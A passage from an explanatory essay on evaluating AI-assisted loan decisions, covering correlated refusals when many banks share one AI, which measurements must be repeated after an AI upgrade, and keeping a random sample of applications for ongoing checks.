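A trial at one bank can't measure what happens when many banks use the same AI. If that AI misjudges an applicant, every bank may refuse them, whereas someone misjudged by one loan officer can apply elsewhere. Similarly, Hadfield and Koh write that when AI agents shop for people in a large market, their mistakes don't distort prices if they are independent and average out to zero, but systematic mistakes can. A regulator could test for shared refusals by sending the same anonymised files to several lenders' systems.

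### What to measure again when the AI improves

A bank that waits a year for repayments may have replaced its AI before it has a result. If a new AI in the worked example fixed 90% of errors and spoiled only 1% of right decisions, and the officers didn't change, the gap between the two orders would double from 2.4 to 4.8 points, but the bank wouldn't have to repeat the whole trial.

| What the bank wants to know | Does it need new human decisions? |
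|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new AI alone | No. It can run the AI on old applications with known outcomes. |
| The AI's c and n when it decides last | No, if officers' first judgements stay the same. It can give the AI the decisions and notes it recorded. |
| Results of selective automation | Mostly no. It can reuse V(x), people's measured accuracy at each AI probability. |
| Officers' c and n when they decide last | Yes, unless it assumes that they respond to the new AI's probabilities as they did to the old one's. |
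| Skill, effort and customers' trust | Yes. |

The AI-last result is therefore much easier to update than the human-last one, provided the bank kept the officers' notes as well as their decisions. The new AI must also not have seen the outcomes of the old applications in training, and those applications must still resemble current ones. The tennis officials changed their calls under review, which is a reason for caution about the second row of the table.

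Published averages are a poor substitute for a firm's own data because they are only as recent as the experiments behind them. This is true even of the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which adds new results as they appear. A bank that receives 40,000 applications a year could permanently assign 5% of them at random. This would give it 2,000 new cases a year, enough to detect a large change in how its officers respond to the AI.
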